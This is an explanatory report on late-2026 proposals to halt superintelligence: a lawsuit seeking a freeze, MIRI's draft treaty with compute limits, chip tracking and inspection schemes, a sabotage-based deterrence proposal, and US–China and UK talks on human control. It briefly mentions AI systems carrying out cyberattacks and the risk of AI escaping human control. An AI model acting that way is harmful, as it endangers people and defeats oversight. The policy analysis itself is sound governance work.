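On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court, seeking a halt without waiting for Congress. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint relies on cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own warnings that the technology might destroy humanity.

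One of the four is the Alliance for Secure AI. In September its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban, saying "a more measured approach" was necessary. Seven weeks later his group asked a court for a freeze.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an account of the complaint, lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. No American statute forbids either by name, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that existing law already prohibits them.

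Private plaintiffs may also have trouble showing harm. Since 2004, this law has required them to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. In 2023 the state's highest court made this easier for organisations by accepting that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as a loss.

The executives' warnings are useful evidence, because a company that has told the public its product might kill everyone cannot easily deny the danger in court. But a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and when the freeze should end, with no agency to write the rules or inspect data centres. An order would also bind only the companies in the case, so competitors in China and elsewhere could carry on. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

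## A draft treaty against superintelligence

Stopping laboratories in every country would take an agreement between governments, because national courts and legislatures cannot stop laboratories abroad. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for a halt, published a full draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on which older treaties they borrow from. The researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it, but the draft is detailed enough to show what policing a worldwide ban would take.

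The idea of a worldwide limit on compute is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the limit at the same level. It left the creation of an inspectorate to later talks, while most of the MIRI draft is about inspection.

### The duty not to build

Under the first article, each government promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from building it, and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system so far beyond people in cognitive performance that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". As with the test of power in Sanders and Casar's bill, there is no safe way to check whether a system meets this definition. Scher and colleagues therefore add a presumption that anyone who trains an AI system beyond the treaty's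 limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, whether work is banned depends on its purpose.

The main model for the MIRI draft is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The MIRI draft follows the form of the NPT's preamble and opening duty, and offers a similar bargain. Members may own AI chips and keep running existing AI models under supervision, while non-members would normally be unable to buy the chips.

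The draft goes beyond the NPT in other ways. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but under the draft nobody may have a superintelligence. NPT members promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, whereas members of the new coalition would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The draft is stricter because Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one failure. The NPT has survived several. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving.

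They want the ban to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. The ban is therefore meant as a moratorium, but the treaty has unlimited duration and no condition for ending it. Miotti's draft, however, allowed its agency to lift the limit after finding compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely.

### A coalition of two

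Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They therefore begin with the two countries and expect them to bring in everyone else by offering security and access to computing or, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

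The objection that a freeze protects the leader weakened the Baruch Plan, and an equal vote partly answers it. China would get a veto over everything the technical body does, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead. An American president might find these terms harder to accept than the inspections.

Taiwan is a difficult case for the treaty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants under a separate arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

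### The limits on training

The draft limits how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a developer may use to train a system.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, up to 10²² FLOPs | No permission needed |
| A new model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve in writing |
| A new model, above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
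| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

In the middle band, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also make exceptions, such as for medical systems or self-driving cars.

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the American bill. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by the middle of 2025, and about 30 had used more than ten times the limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Companies could keep running those models but could not train successors on a similar scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and it required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

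Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but their draft treaty limits the compute used to train it. They chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, and because inspectors can count chips.

### Finding the chips

Governments would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it under monitoring within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would usually have to move into a monitored building, but their owners could keep using them over the internet.

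The limit on unregistered clusters has to be low enough that nobody can do much with one. A group can own up to 16 H100s without registering. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and work at half their maximum speed, which gives about 989 trillion operations a second each, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for all 16. At that rate, the group would need 63 million seconds, or two years, to perform the 10²⁴ operations needed to train a forbidden model. It could do this in secret only if it kept the chips running throughout and none of its staff revealed the project.

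The same sum gives the times for larger clusters.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOPs | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The registration limit does much less to protect the rule on existing models than the rule on new ones. Anyone can download a capable open model, and 16 unregistered chips could give it the forbidden amount of further training in 73 days. The technical body may lower the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possibility, but that would only double the time needed.

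The largest clusters are easy to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre. To find smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and informers. Smuggling makes this harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

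The paper's timetable allows one day to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000 and a hundred days for those above 100. Finding the rest would take two years, although the treaty text requires it within 120 days. In two years, a hidden cluster of 50 chips could complete three runs at the upper limit, each taking less than eight months.

New chips are easier to track because the advanced ones depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered building, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

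### Checking what the chips do

A registered data centre with 100,000 chips could break the upper limit in an afternoon, so annual inspections would not be enough. The draft requires continuous checks, with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The inspectors must distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which engineers call inference. One way is to account for every chip's time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which the operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to check that the results match. The operator must then show that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden training run.

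Checking a data centre by repeating its jobs leaves little room for error. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOPs would take a single H100 about 280,000 hours, which is only 0.4 per cent of the 72 million chip-hours that a centre with 100,000 chips has in a month. Repeating jobs also requires a computer that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves and give each group only a slow link to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could do this with small changes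 to existing equipment, whereas most of the other methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of further research. Under the draft treaty, chips that inspectors cannot check must stay switched off, so data centres would sit idle if the method for checking them were not ready.

All this assumes that running an existing model is harmless. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was, because it was not obvious that models could contribute much to building a superintelligence. By late 2026 AI companies were using their models in research every day, so inspectors would now have to check what people ask the models to do as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues did not know how difficult that would be, and warned that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

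### Better algorithms and the limits on research

Critics of compute limits often point out that training becomes more efficient over time. Scher and colleagues agree, and cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOPs today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and 16 unregistered chips could train it in nine days. To keep the same protection, governments would have to divide the registration limit by three each year. After three years the limit would be less than one chip, and inspections would soon have to cover home computers.

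The draft treaty would also restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into projects that may continue under supervision and projects that nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. These restrictions would enforce relinquishment in Joy's sense. Work on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

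A ban on publishing better AI training methods would restrict speech. Since 1946 American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule is constitutional. The ban would affect far more people than the nuclear rule, many of whom now publish freely.

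The treaty would also require surveillance. The draft suggests interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues argue that this need not affect many people. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are essential, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

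Scher and colleagues' better reply is that watching a few thousand specialists now could spare the rest of the population later, because if algorithms keep improving, a government that wants to keep the ban must eventually monitor everyone's computers. That is persuasive only if the research limits work. They admit that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to find. Even large programs can stay hidden, as Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, did for about 17 years with tens of thousands of staff.

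The draft therefore relies heavily on informers. Members would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. The two men who exposed Biopreparat had to defect without any such promise. An AI researcher who thinks a secret project might kill everyone also has a stronger motive to report it than most weapons scientists had.

### Countries that refuse or leave

If a country defied the ban, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, Article 12, which has no equivalent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing, stop once the threat had gone, and not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

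Such an attack could start a war. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and the target might be a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran, unlike Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right is a response to an armed attack, and running a data centre is not an armed attack.

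Scher and colleagues answer that frightened governments would attack in any case, and that clear rules make them less likely to misjudge what provokes an attack. This is plausible for a country that wants to avoid trouble, because it can admit inspectors and prove that it has nothing to hide. Clear rules help less if the attacker is wrong about what the other country is doing, because any member may act on evidence it considers credible. Inspectors in Iraq, for example, remained convinced for years that the country was hiding biological weapons it had destroyed.

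A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and must first surrender or disable its large clusters. This might work for a small country, but nobody could make the United States or China do it. Scher and colleagues mention a remedy that they left out of the draft treaty: the two countries would each install switches that let the other permanently shut down their chips. Neither army would like that, but it would make leaving the treaty much less rewarding.

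### Two governments with a veto

The draft gives the United States and China a great deal of power. They alone can amend it, and the other members must accept the result. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole Council, so either country could block one on its own territory. The Council also reviews any attack afterwards, and if it can act only by consensus, either country could prevent a finding against itself. The UN Security Council veto has weakened the Biological Weapons Convention in the same way.

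An earlier version spread power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 and a conference in which every member has one vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten. A simple majority could order an inspection, and no country could block one on its own territory, but the great powers might well refuse to join on those terms.

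Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects who leads in AI and because two governments can change the rules faster than fifteen. The vetoes also matter less at registered sites, where inspectors would always be present without needing a vote. They matter most at secret sites, where the two countries would have to rely on their own spies. The draft treaty forbids members to hide anything from satellites and similar monitoring.

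Scher and colleagues respond to the wider charge that all this could help authoritarian governments by arguing that a race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon will find this a strong reason to prefer the treaty, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away will see the treaty as creating new surveillance powers now in exchange for protection against a distant danger.

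### Deterrence without a treaty

Some of the same fears led Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) to propose a system of deterrence that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the argument, a state that builds a superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Its rivals are worse off either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for instance with cyberattacks. Knowing this, the state may decide not to start. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics partly by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage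 anyway.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Nuclear retaliation can wait until after an attack, which is hard to miss, but sabotage has to come before the superintelligence is finished, and outsiders may not know how close it is. If American satellites spotted a large new data centre in western China under the treaty, American inspectors would already be inside, or their exclusion would be a warning. Under deterrence alone, the president would have to guess whether the data centre runs a shopping site or trains a superintelligence, and sabotaging a harmless one could start a conflict.

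*Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI for good, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. It also warns that if states learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which would make the standoff much more dangerous. The paper still regards deterrence as promising, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was close. Deterrence would also slow both sides down, whereas in a race each speeds the other up.

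The treaty and the deterrence proposal have more in common than their aims suggest, since the treaty's twelfth article is itself a threat of sabotage. The treaty adds an agreed limit and a way for a country to show that it has stayed below that limit, both of which make the threat less likely to misfire. Deterrence has the advantage that it could begin before countries agree on anything.

### Human control in the diplomacy of late 2026

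Governments have so far agreed to much less than either proposal would require. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held talks on AI in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected such restrictions. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, urged safeguards at the White House that month, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), mentioned working together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence". Using that term for all AI will make a ban on superintelligence harder to negotiate until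 the two governments choose a separate term for what the ban would cover.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is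 involved in the decision, so both countries could easily keep the promise without changing much. The promise also puts no limit on what companies build.

MIRI expects governments to adopt its treaty in stages. In its summary, they first share some information, track chips within each country, and jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking power grids. They then set up secure lines of communication between officials, and only after that negotiate limits on training. The channel agreed in September fits the second stage. The leaders announced nothing about tracking chips, although every later stage depends on it.

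Britain has its own plan for 2027, when it will lead the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the core principle that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI that improves itself "has come a lot closer in recent months". His proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for developers to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These rules would regulate how AI is built without forbidding it.

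In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should forbid superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to forbid it everywhere. He thinks all governments should be able to agree in principle, because none gains from a machine that nobody can control. This holds if they all believe the machine is uncontrollable, but some may believe they can control it, which is why the MIRI draft needs so many inspectors.

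Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control could amount to a ban if governments took it literally, because it would forbid building a superintelligence until someone could show how to control it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's government, which declined to support Sobel's bill in September, has not concluded that the principle requires a ban.
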